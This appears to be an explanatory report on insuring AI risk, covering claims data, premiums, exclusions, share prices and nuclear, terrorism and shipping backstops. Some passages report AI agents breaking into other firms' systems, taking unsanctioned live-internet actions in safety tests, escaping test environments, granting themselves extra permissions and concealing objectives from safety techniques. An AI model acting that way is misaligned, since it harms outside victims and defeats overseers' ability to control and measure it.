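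Old claims are still useful for estimating what an accident will cost. Restoring a database, notifying customers and hiring lawyers cost much the same whether a criminal or an AI agent caused the damage. In the earlier example of a manufacturer's agent that shut down a distributor, an insurer could have estimated the $15 million loss fairly well from ordinary cyber claims. It would have been much harder to estimate the chance that the agent would enter the distributor's system.

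With so few claims, researchers have turned to public databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. *Understanding AI risk*, a 2026 study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, used four of them. The number of cases grew by between 29.7 and 62.2 per cent a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, the lower rate would mean an almost fourfold rise in cases and the higher rate a more than elevenfold rise. An insurer that used these rates to forecast its claims would therefore arrive at very different premiums depending on which database it chose.

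Eling warns against using them in that way. The number of recorded cases can rise because AI has become more dangerous, but also because more people use it, journalists report more failures, or a database covers more sources. None of the growth rates measures the cost of the incidents, so a thousand embarrassing chatbot answers could add more to the count than one ruined computer network.

One of the databases, run by the OECD, also records what went wrong. Accountability problems appear in 95.5 per cent of its cases, which makes them too common to help an insurer tell good customers from bad ones. Human oversight is more informative, because the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high in systems without it as in fully supervised ones. Part of that gap may exist because unsupervised systems do different work, such as driving vehicles, so adding a supervisor would not necessarily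 halve the harm.

Eling thinks insurers can cover some AI losses with carefully written policies. These include operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost, some liability claims, and cyber attacks in which criminals use AI. He considers it much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme events with few precedents. The manufacturer's case falls in between, because the loss was limited but several insurers could dispute which of them should pay. For the risks that insurers accept, he recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on imagined scenarios.

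### Can tests replace claims?

When claims data are scarce, an insurer could test the agent instead. This works for Munich Re's performance guarantees because the test measures the same error rate that the policy covers. To price damage to outsiders, the insurer also has to know how often an error leads to a claim and how much the claim would cost. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration that anyone can derive such a price from a test score.

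Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re considers existing tests unfit for underwriting because they mostly measure how well a model performs on fixed tasks, not how it fails. Safety tests come closer to what an insurer wants. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. But an insurer needs a rate per customer per year rather than per test run. That rate has to reflect the customer's permissions and safeguards, and the insurer also needs to know what the damage would cost.

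Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent breaks into someone else's system once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 99 per cent chance of missing this behaviour. If 1,000 firms each gave the agent 10,000 tasks a year, it would break into about ten systems a year.

Proeve also objects that some insurers do the testing themselves, so the results aren't independent. This matters more to a reinsurer or an outside investor than to the insurer, which loses money if it overrates a bad system. He would prefer an independent body that stands between insurers and customers, as a credit rating agency does between lenders and borrowers.

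*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing the risk from records of what an agent does in use, combined with where a firm has deployed it and how much the firm's customers could lose. This would avoid some of the weaknesses of laboratory tests. An insurer could, for example, charge more for an agent that often tries passwords it has no permission to use. But estimating how often such behaviour leads to an expensive claim would still require data from past claims.

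### Cyber, aircraft and satellites

Optimists reply that insurers have struggled with new technologies before. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London wrote aviation policies in 1911 and stopped the next year after a series of crashes. Insurers now cover airlines for a billion dollars or more per accident. They also insure satellites, although they have few launches to learn from and engineers keep changing the rockets. So an insurer evidently doesn't need thousands of past claims to offer a price.

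Satellites are the most encouraging of these examples because they too can share a design fault, and their insurance market survived one. Around 2001, Boeing's customers learned that the solar panels on six satellites of the same model were losing power faster than expected, and insurers faced several large claims with one cause. But there were only six satellites, and most satellite insurance covers the owner's own property, so the insurer knows the largest possible payment before launch. A fault in a popular AI model could affect thousands of firms and produce claims from outsiders unknown to the insurer.

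Aircraft have shared faults as well. Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators traced both crashes partly to the same flight control software. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. No aviation insurer could have paid if every 737 MAX had crashed on the same day, but a flaw in an aircraft usually causes one accident at a time. Airlines also fly the same model for decades, and regulators must approve design changes, so an insurer's records stay relevant for much longer than they would for an AI model. However, once someone notices a fault, a developer can switch off its AI model faster than regulators can ground an aircraft.

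Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and CSIS says it took roughly 20 years to mature. The first policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow cover and very low limits. Insurers could price the risk with more confidence only after large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them a record of claims. If AI insurance developed at the same speed, it would mature in the mid-2040s.

CSIS also argues that cyber losses are more likely than AI losses to stay within one organisation, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. NotPetya is a strong counterexample, since it spread through the networks of many companies within days. Cyber insurers have managed this risk partly by excluding some of the worst attacks. Their history therefore suggests that insurance is more likely to work for a company whose agent ruins one customer's database than for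 the victims of a fault in a model that thousands of companies use.

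## What do premiums, limits and exclusions reveal about the scale of AI risk?

An insurer's prices and refusals are a limited guide to how dangerous AI is, because the insurer only has to estimate what it might pay itself, which is a much narrower question than how much harm an AI agent could do. It does have a reason to make that estimate carefully, since it loses its own money if it misjudges the risk.

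### The parts of a premium

A premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's expenses, the cost of tying up capital, and the risk that the insurer has misjudged the claims. Insurers rarely publish what they charge for large AI policies, but suppose one charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays up to $50 million. If every claim would use up the whole limit, an insurer that expects at least to break even must estimate the yearly chance of a claim at 2 per cent or less ($1 million divided by $50 million).

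The insurer's real estimate is probably well below that. The table splits the same premium in two ways.

| Part of the premium | Familiar risk | Poorly understood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Expenses, including the broker's commission | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Charge for capital and uncertainty | $150,000 | $550,000 |
| Total premium | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
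| Chance of a full loss | 1.2% | 0.4% |

An outsider who saw only the $1 million could not tell which column applied. If some of the expected claims are for small losses, the chance of a full loss is lower still. Investment income raises the chance of a full loss at which an insurer can break even. An insurer that earned 4 per cent a year and paid claims four years after collecting the premium could break even with a chance of about 2.3 per cent.

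The charge for uncertainty can make up most of the price. In its proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would want a return of 10 to 14 per cent a year. That return is the expected loss plus a charge of 4 to 6 times that loss, a multiple it puts at roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds. Reading a 12 per cent payment as a 12 per cent chance of disaster would therefore overstate the assumed risk sixfold. If the premium for the $50 million policy included a proportionally similar charge, the implied chance of a full loss would be only 0.3 or 0.4 per cent.

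Premiums for most AI cover don't show how large the risk is, because insurers set them without estimating it. Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that technology companies can add AI cover to a standard errors and omissions policy without any assessment of how their models behave. The insurer bases the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a firm selling payroll software. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Low premiums for this kind of cover are therefore no evidence that AI is safe.

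### Losses above the limit

Two developers might each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster for which they are liable. The first developer's disaster would do $50 million of damage and the second's $500 billion. An insurer that had sold each of them a $50 million policy would pay out $50 million for either disaster, so it would expect claims of $500,000 a year on each policy and charge both developers the same premium. The expected harm, however, is $500,000 a year from the first developer and $5 billion a year from the second.

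The price does put a ceiling on how likely the insurer thinks the larger disaster is, because a $500 billion loss would also use up the $50 million. But that ceiling is too high to be reassuring, since a 2 per cent annual chance of a $500 billion loss averages $10 billion a year, ten thousand times the premium.

The limit isn't much more informative, since it depends on both what customers want and what insurers offer. A start-up with $20 million in assets has little reason to buy $1 billion of cover, because its owners can't lose more than the $20 million. A company as rich as Anthropic may prefer to pay moderate losses itself. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is the amount it and its insurers agreed on, and either side could believe that the worst case was far larger.

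Premiums also don't reflect harm that no court would make the policyholder pay for, such as the sales that many shops lose in a blackout. Lawyers who advise policyholders wrote in Bloomberg Law that insurance might become largely irrelevant if AI did harm on a "civilizational scale".

Bankruptcy also limits what an insurer can lose. An insurer with $10 billion of capital might have sold policies on which it would owe $40 billion if one popular model failed. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year, expected claims are $400 million a year, but the insurer's shareholders expect to lose only $100 million a year because they can lose no more than the $10 billion. Regulators try to stop insurers from relying on this limit, but they can act only on exposures that someone has counted, and few insurers have counted their silent AI cover.

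Some insurers may also deliberately sell AI cover at a loss. Proeve calls total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial", so a large insurer could lose money on every such policy with little effect on its overall results. It might accept the loss to gain experience or to win the customer's other business. The 2 per cent calculation fails in that case, because it assumes the insurer expects at least to break even.

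### Two readings of the insurers' withdrawal

Because prices tell us so little, people look at what insurers refuse to cover. One interpretation is that exclusions and tiny limits are expert evidence that the danger is large, since insurers would not lightly turn away paying customers. CSIS reports that the boards of the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates rank AI second only to geopolitics among their risks, though the ranking may include the insurers' own use of AI. Insurers were also not simply panicking over the news, since Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

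Insurers may instead be restricting cover because of missing data, unclear law and the fear of correlated claims, and would do so even if the danger were small. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of capital could sell 400 policies of $25 million each to firms that use the same model, and that the chance of a fault triggering all of them is one in 1,000 a year. Expected claims are $10 million a year, or $25,000 per policy, and many customers would pay several times that. The insurer would still refuse most of these customers, because the fault would wipe out its capital. Adverse selection can also make insurers cut back cover, even if the average customer is not dangerous.

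Insurers' withdrawal is stronger evidence that AI poses a large danger if they rarely withdraw from modest risks that they don't understand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is large, and insurers would withdraw in 90 per cent of cases where it is large and 80 per cent of cases where it is small but poorly understood. By Bayes' rule, seeing insurers withdraw should raise that person's estimate from 10 per cent to only about 11 per cent. If insurers would withdraw in just 20 per cent of cases where the danger is small, the estimate should rise to about 33 per cent.

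Counting exclusions can also make insurers seem more worried than they are. CSIS describes a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that shows whether eight types of business policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 have cover available. But businesses buy different policies for different losses. If each risk were covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 combinations would be excluded and every risk would still be insured. It is more worrying that some AI risks are excluded under all eight policies.

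Insurers are selling some of the cover they are removing elsewhere. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Cowbell will start selling an AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority, and may pay claims for bodily injury and property damage. An insurer would be unlikely to offer this to small firms if it expected such claims to be frequent and ruinous, although a low limit would reduce its losses if it had misjudged the risk.

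*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that few cyber insurers have adopted exclusions that would stop a victim such as Hugging Face from claiming. This also suggests that insurers don't think such attacks are likely to bankrupt them, since cyber policies would be the obvious place to exclude them. However, Stewarts expects brokers and customers to resist any such exclusion fiercely, so insurers may be keeping the cover because they have to.

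Almost everyone quoted on this subject has a financial interest in it. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports John Doyle's warning that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle runs a broker that earns its money by arranging cover, and his warning is about confusing wording, not about whether AI is safe. Start-ups that sell AI insurance benefit from fear of AI and from other insurers' withdrawal. The insurers that withdraw may benefit too. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised them on AI exclusions, told an interviewer that insurers had once decided to "exclude cyber losses and create an entirely new category of product" and were now doing the same with AI. If she is right, some exclusions are the first step in selling the cover separately.

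### Terrorism, cyber and asbestos

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies without charging for it. After the attacks, reinsurers stopped covering it and insurers asked for permission to exclude it, which 45 states had granted by early 2002. In November 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and promised that the government would share very large losses. Insurers could set their own prices, and cover became cheaper and easier to find over the next few years. The promise reduced what an attack could cost insurers without making an attack less likely, so insurers had evidently objected mainly to the size of the possible loss.

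The insurers' retreat was also a poor guide to later attacks. In the law's first 20 years, the Treasury never certified an attack as large enough to trigger the government's share. This doesn't prove that the risk was low in 2002, since better security or luck may explain it. Some insurers still sold terrorism cover. Warren Buffett told shareholders in early 2002 that Berkshire Hathaway had sold several airlines $1 billion of liability cover for terrorism.

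The history of cyber insurance shows that both exclusions and prices can mislead about the scale of a risk. Insurers excluded data losses early on, but cyber risk proved insurable, and GlobalData expects cyber premiums to reach $18.3 billion in 2027, according to Reuters. Cover was later cheap even though the risk was not small. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics whose work CSIS summarises, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover. Ransomware claims then soared, and by late 2021 Marsh's index of American cyber insurance prices had more than doubled in a year, so prices in 2018 had been a very poor guide to the risk.

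Insurers have sometimes recognised a danger early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurance company Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to insure asbestos workers because they presumed that the work damaged health. The great wave of asbestos lawsuits came decades later. The refusal was informative because the same companies insured people in most other jobs. An exclusion that applies to every business using generative AI does not distinguish dangerous uses from safe ones. Willingness to sell cover is weak evidence of safety too, since liability insurers kept covering asbestos manufacturers for decades.

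These cases mostly support the second reading. The AI exclusions are good evidence that insurers think one cause could produce more claims than they can pay, but poor evidence of how likely that is.

### What share prices add

Shareholders also risk money on AI, and they appear untroubled. In October 2026 Anthropic warned them that its technology could endanger humanity. On 19 November, their first day of trading, its shares closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

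A shareholder who pays $97 can lose only $97. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares in issue were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a disaster bankrupted the company, its shareholders would lose the same amount whether the damage was $2 trillion or $200 trillion. Like a premium, the share price therefore doesn't reflect damage above a limit, though its limit is much higher.

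A risk of ruin should still lower the share price somewhat. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If investors agreed with him and valued the shares at nothing in that event, a $97 share would be worth between $108 and $129 without the risk. Nobody could detect a discount of that size in the price, because analysts disagree by more than that about Anthropic's future profits. The Tech Portal reports estimates from $92, Morningstar's figure for fair value today, to $155, Melius Research's target for two years ahead.

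A more capable model may also increase both the danger and the profits. Suppose it adds a 10 per cent chance of bankrupting the company but makes the company 20 per cent more valuable if it survives. A $100 share is then worth 90 per cent of $120, or $108, so taking the risk raises the share price. Some buyers also have other reasons to pay more. Nvidia and Microsoft, which took part in the private share sale, sell chips or computing to AI companies.

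The risk of extinction is even harder to infer from share prices. An investor who expected extinction would gain nothing by selling, because they would not survive to spend the money. Widespread expectation of extinction is more likely to raise interest rates, because people would have less reason to save, but rates also change for many other reasons.

Share prices are more useful for accidents that a company would survive. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says safety failures could hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply the day it disclosed a serious incident, the drop would roughly estimate the incident's cost to the company. That cost would include both expected damages and lost sales, so the drop could greatly overstate or understate the harm to the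 victims.

### What the warnings add

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But length does not measure danger. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people see as a threat to civilisation, ranks second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words.

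Lawyers have good reason to include almost any risk. If leaving out a warning could add $10 billion to what shareholders won in court after a disaster, and drafting it costs $1,000, the warning is worth adding when the chance of the disaster is greater than one in ten million. The company would hesitate only if the warning put buyers off, and it evidently didn't put off enough of them to spoil the sale. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics also accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

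A company selling shares has a reason to understate dangers too. The newsletter thezvi, whose author takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Prospectuses normally have this focus because American law requires companies to tell buyers what could hurt their investment. The warnings that Boston 25 News quotes therefore tend to end with some version of "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic would not have to disclose a harm to outsiders that cost the company nothing.

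The most useful passages describe what has already happened. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic discloses that some models have evaded the limits of their networks and test environments and given themselves extra permissions. According to Nolan, Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended. These disclosures are better evidence than a warning about what "could" happen, because the company is reporting facts about its own field that customers and regulators can ask it to document. However, they don't include the probability of a catastrophe or an estimate of its cost.

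### Prices that would be informative

Quotes for high layers of cover would reveal much more about the scale of AI risk than the price of a $50 million policy. For example, insurers might quote a developer for two layers of $100 million, one starting at $1 billion of losses and the other at $10 billion. Prices of $2 million for the lower layer and $1.8 million for the higher one would suggest that insurers expect most losses that reach $1 billion to pass $10 billion. If the higher layer were priced at only $50,000, they would seem to think such growth rare. The comparison would be imperfect, since insurers probably add a larger charge for uncertainty to the higher layer. Brokers such as Aon and Marsh see quotes and refusals from many insurers, and could publish averages without naming their customers.

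A different kind of contract could put a price on the risk of a disaster that nobody can insure in full. Reinsurers already trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if the whole industry's losses from a hurricane pass a threshold. An AI version might pay $100 million if insured losses from AI passed $100 billion. A seller who charged $1 million a year for it and expected at least to break even would be putting the yearly chance of such a loss at no more than 1 per cent.

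AI Frontiers suggests three possible triggers for the bonds it proposes: an industry-wide threshold, a court award, or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. A court award would be accurate but slow. A bond triggered by a measurable event would pay out quickly, but its price would reflect the chance of the event rather than the chance of any resulting harm.

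Investors in such a bond pay at the start, so its price would not depend on whether an insurer might fail. But an AI disaster would probably also hit technology shares, and investors would want a higher return for that risk. Differences between developers might therefore be more informative than the general level of prices. If two developers issued bonds with identical terms and investors wanted 14 per cent from one and 10 per cent from the other, the extra return common to both would largely cancel out of the four-point difference.

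AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. As with the exclusions, though, investors might refuse only because they couldn't work out when the bond would pay. If a bond did sell, its price would be easier to interpret once people began trading it. If the price fell on the day of an incident like the Hugging Face breach, most of the fall would come from investors' new view of the risk, because the bond's terms wouldn't have changed.

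## How have governments dealt with other risks too large for private insurers?

When private insurers would not sell enough cover for a disaster, governments have sometimes decided by law who pays for it. They have done so for nuclear power and terrorism in the United States and for international shipping, and all three arrangements are more than 20 years old. After a serious nuclear accident, most of the money would come from the owners of other reactors. After a terrorist attack, the government would share the cost with insurers. Shipowners insure one another through mutuals, which are insurers they own jointly, and national laws and treaties limit what a shipowner owes.

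### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American insurers would offer a reactor owner only about $60 million of liability cover, and manufacturers warned that they would not build commercial reactors without more protection. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million and committed the government to paying $500 million of that. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with money from reactor owners.

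Private insurance still pays first for nuclear accidents. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 guide *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of each reactor site buy $500 million of liability cover. Only one pool of insurers sells it, and the average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the scheme owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This is called a retrospective premium, because it falls due only after an accident. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. If a court finds that these premiums may not cover the damage, each owner owes up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The scheme has 95 reactors, including one in California that no longer operates.

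| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | One policy | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Extra 5 per cent | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

The total is 54 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had. Victims might wait years for much of it, because the law limits owners' payments to roughly $25 million per reactor per year. At that rate, owners would need more than six years to pay the retrospective premiums in full.

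The $16.26 billion is also the cap on liability for the accident. If damages exceed the cap, the act commits Congress to decide whether victims need more disaster relief, but it doesn't promise any particular sum. Once payments pass 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

Victims therefore give up the right to sue for anything above the cap, even if the reactor's owner or designer could afford to pay more. In return, they do not have to prove that anyone was careless after an accident that the regulator classes as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Supreme Court upheld this exchange in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to step in if the money ran out.

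The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. This leaves no "silent cover", which is cover under a policy that neither includes nor excludes a risk explicitly. A family with a contaminated house can't claim on its home insurance, but the insurers in the nuclear pool know the most they could lose at any one site.

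The only large test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers had $140 million available. They sent adjusters to give evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has yet required the owners of other reactors to pay a retrospective premium.

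A worse accident could exceed the cap. In 2023 Japan's government estimated that compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster would reach 9.2 trillion yen (roughly $60 billion), nearly four times the American cap. Japanese law doesn't limit what a reactor owner owes, but Tepco, the plant's owner, could not have paid that much on its own. The government advanced the money and is recovering it from Tepco and other power companies over decades.

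### Terrorism

When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 2001, construction projects stalled because lenders required it, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 created a government backstop, which is a public promise to pay losses above a set amount. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their customers can turn it down (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

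The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of insured losses. Insured losses from certified attacks must also exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer pays claims up to a deductible equal to 20 per cent of the premiums it earned the year before on the kinds of policy the programme covers. The government pays 80 per cent of the losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

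Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion from those policies last year and now faces $1.4 billion of claims from one attack. The insurer pays the first $400 million as its deductible. The government pays $800 million of the remaining $1 billion and the insurer pays $200 million, so the attack costs the insurer $600 million in all.

The programme applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses in a year. Beyond that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything, so policyholders would recover only part of their insured losses unless Congress voted extra money.

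Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise, but the Treasury may have to recover money afterwards. If insurers' own payments for the year fall short of a set amount, recently around $50 billion, the Treasury must collect the shortfall, or the amount the government spent if that is less, plus 40 per cent, through surcharges on commercial insurance across the country. Other businesses, including some that had never bought terrorism cover, would therefore end up paying after a moderate attack, while taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a very large one.

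People injured in an attack can still sue, for example over a building's poor security, but only in federal court. The programme does not pay punitive damages. A business that declined terrorism cover gets nothing for its own losses.

The programme can cover some cyber attacks. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that cyber liability policies fall within it, although most professional liability policies do not. The attack must also meet the law's definition of terrorism. It must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, generally cause damage inside the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2022 that many cyber attacks might not qualify.

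A criminal who shuts down a hospital for ransom wants money, so the Treasury might well refuse to certify the attack as terrorism. An AI agent that broke into a power company's network while doing a routine job would be even less likely to qualify, because nobody would have been trying to coerce anyone. Insurers would then have to pay for the damage without the government's help, even if it was as severe as that from a terrorist attack.

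No one knows how well the programme would work in practice, because the Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The programme expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would extend it to 2034 and raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. In September the Senate unanimously passed a different extension to 2034, so the two chambers still had to agree on one version (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

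### Shipping

Shipowners began forming mutuals in the nineteenth century to insure liabilities that ordinary marine insurers would not fully cover. These mutuals, called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, pay for injuries to crew, damage to cargo, pollution and wreck removal. Twelve of them belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, which says its members cover about 87 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs have no outside shareholders. Members pay contributions known as calls, and a club can ask them for more if claims are higher than expected.

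The owner's club pays the first $10 million of a claim, apart from any deductible. All twelve clubs share the next $90 million through a pool. Above $100 million, they rely mainly on reinsurance they buy together, which takes the cover to $3.35 billion for 2026–27, according to the UK P&I Club (2025). The clubs also own Hydra, a reinsurance company in Bermuda that keeps part of the risk and the premiums for it.

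If a claim exceeded all the reinsurance, the clubs could make an "overspill call" on every member, including owners whose ships weren't involved in the accident. This resembles the nuclear industry's retrospective premium, but the amount depends on each ship's size. Members' liability for these calls had no fixed maximum until February 1996, according to The Swedish Club's *Rule 24 Overspill calls*. The limit is now 2.5 per cent of the amount to which an owner could limit its liability for property damage under a 1976 treaty, as the Shipowners' Club explains. If that amount were $20 million for a ship, its owner would owe at most $500,000.

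Reinsurers have begun to restrict cover for cyber attacks in shipping too. For malicious cyber losses above $750 million, they now pay at most $1.6 billion a year in total. The shipowners' insurance clubs have agreed to share any shortfall among themselves, so shipowners have not lost cover. If an AI agent disabled a ship's steering and nobody had intended any harm, lawyers could still argue about whether the loss was "malicious".

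Victims of a shipping accident mainly give up the right to full damages. Governments have long let shipowners limit what they owe according to the size or value of the ship, originally to encourage people to risk sending ships to sea. Owners usually lose this protection if they were seriously at fault themselves, though the test differs between countries. Many of the mutual clubs that insure shipowners also require the owner to pay the victim before the club reimburses the owner, so a club may refuse some claims if the owner is bankrupt.

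Governments have made oil pollution insurance compulsory for many tankers. Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy oil must carry a certificate of insurance. The owner is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit based on the ship's size, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If that isn't enough, an international fund paid for by companies that receive oil by sea raises the total compensation available to about $280 million. Countries that have joined a further fund can draw on roughly $1 billion in all. The United States is not part of this system and has its own insurance requirement and oil spill fund.

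These limits have sometimes been far too low. When the tanker Prestige broke up off the coast of Spain in 2002, the treaty system at the time could pay only about €172 million. Spanish courts later assessed the damage at about €1.6 billion and held the ship's insurance club liable for up to $1 billion. The club has fought the judgment in the English courts for years.

Shipping's shared insurance pool has faced large claims far more often than the nuclear and terrorism programmes have. The UK P&I Club's *Annual Report* mentions that one container ship sank and another caught fire within a few weeks of each other in 2025, and describes the club's contributions to the pool as significant.

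In March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers, and the port closed for weeks. The ship's owner and operator asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million under an American law of 1851. In May 2026, shortly before the trial on that question, they settled with the state of Maryland for $2.25 billion, more than 50 times the limit they had sought (gCaptain, *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case*).

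The table shows how the clubs' arrangements for 2024–25, as described by the International Group of P&I Clubs, would divide the settlement if their cover paid all of it.

| Part of the settlement | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through the pool | $90 million |
| $100 million to $2.1 billion | Mainly reinsurers, with part kept by Hydra | $2,000 million |
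| Above $2.1 billion | Separate overspill reinsurance | $150 million |

This settlement alone would reach the top layer of cover without requiring an overspill call on members. But it doesn't compensate everyone. An estimate in gCaptain puts the economic damage at more than $5 billion. Since 1927, American maritime law has generally barred claims for lost income unless the claimant's own property was damaged. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a federal judge had rejected most of the economic claims over the collapse. Many local businesses may therefore recover nothing, even though the ship had enough insurance for a record settlement.

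### Do liability caps subsidise an industry?

Critics say that a liability cap is a subsidy, because it makes victims or taxpayers bear a cost the industry should pay. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion. Under Price-Anderson, victims would have no legal claim to about $84 billion of that loss, so the cap is worth about $840,000 a year to an owner who could otherwise have paid the full amount. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the cap would be worth about $8.4 million a year.

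Estimates of the subsidy vary widely because nobody can measure the small probability of a severe accident well. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new reactor. The subsidy probably exists but may well be small, unless severe accidents are more likely than the official studies assume.

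Supporters of caps reply that private insurers would offer no cover without them. Trout argues that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive, and that bankruptcy limits what a company can pay anyway. If a reactor owner has $8 billion in assets, victims of a $16 billion accident could recover at most $8 billion without the act, but the whole loss with it. A cap therefore helps victims if it comes with compulsory funds that exceed what the company could pay. If the owner had $60 billion, the cap would leave victims of an accident larger than $16 billion worse off.

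Trout would also make only one company liable for each accident. If the operator, designer and suppliers all had to buy liability insurance, the same insurers might sell policies to several of them and face several claims from one accident. With one policy per site, insurers can offer a higher limit.

Private insurers will cover some of the risk of a nuclear accident. In 1957, US insurers were already offering $60 million of cover, nearly $700 million in today's money. They now provide $500 million, so cover has not kept up with inflation. This supports the claim that insurers won't offer billions for a single site. But a nuclear industry can grow without a cap on liability. Japan built more than 50 reactors under unlimited liability, with a legal promise that the government would help if an accident cost more than the owner could pay.

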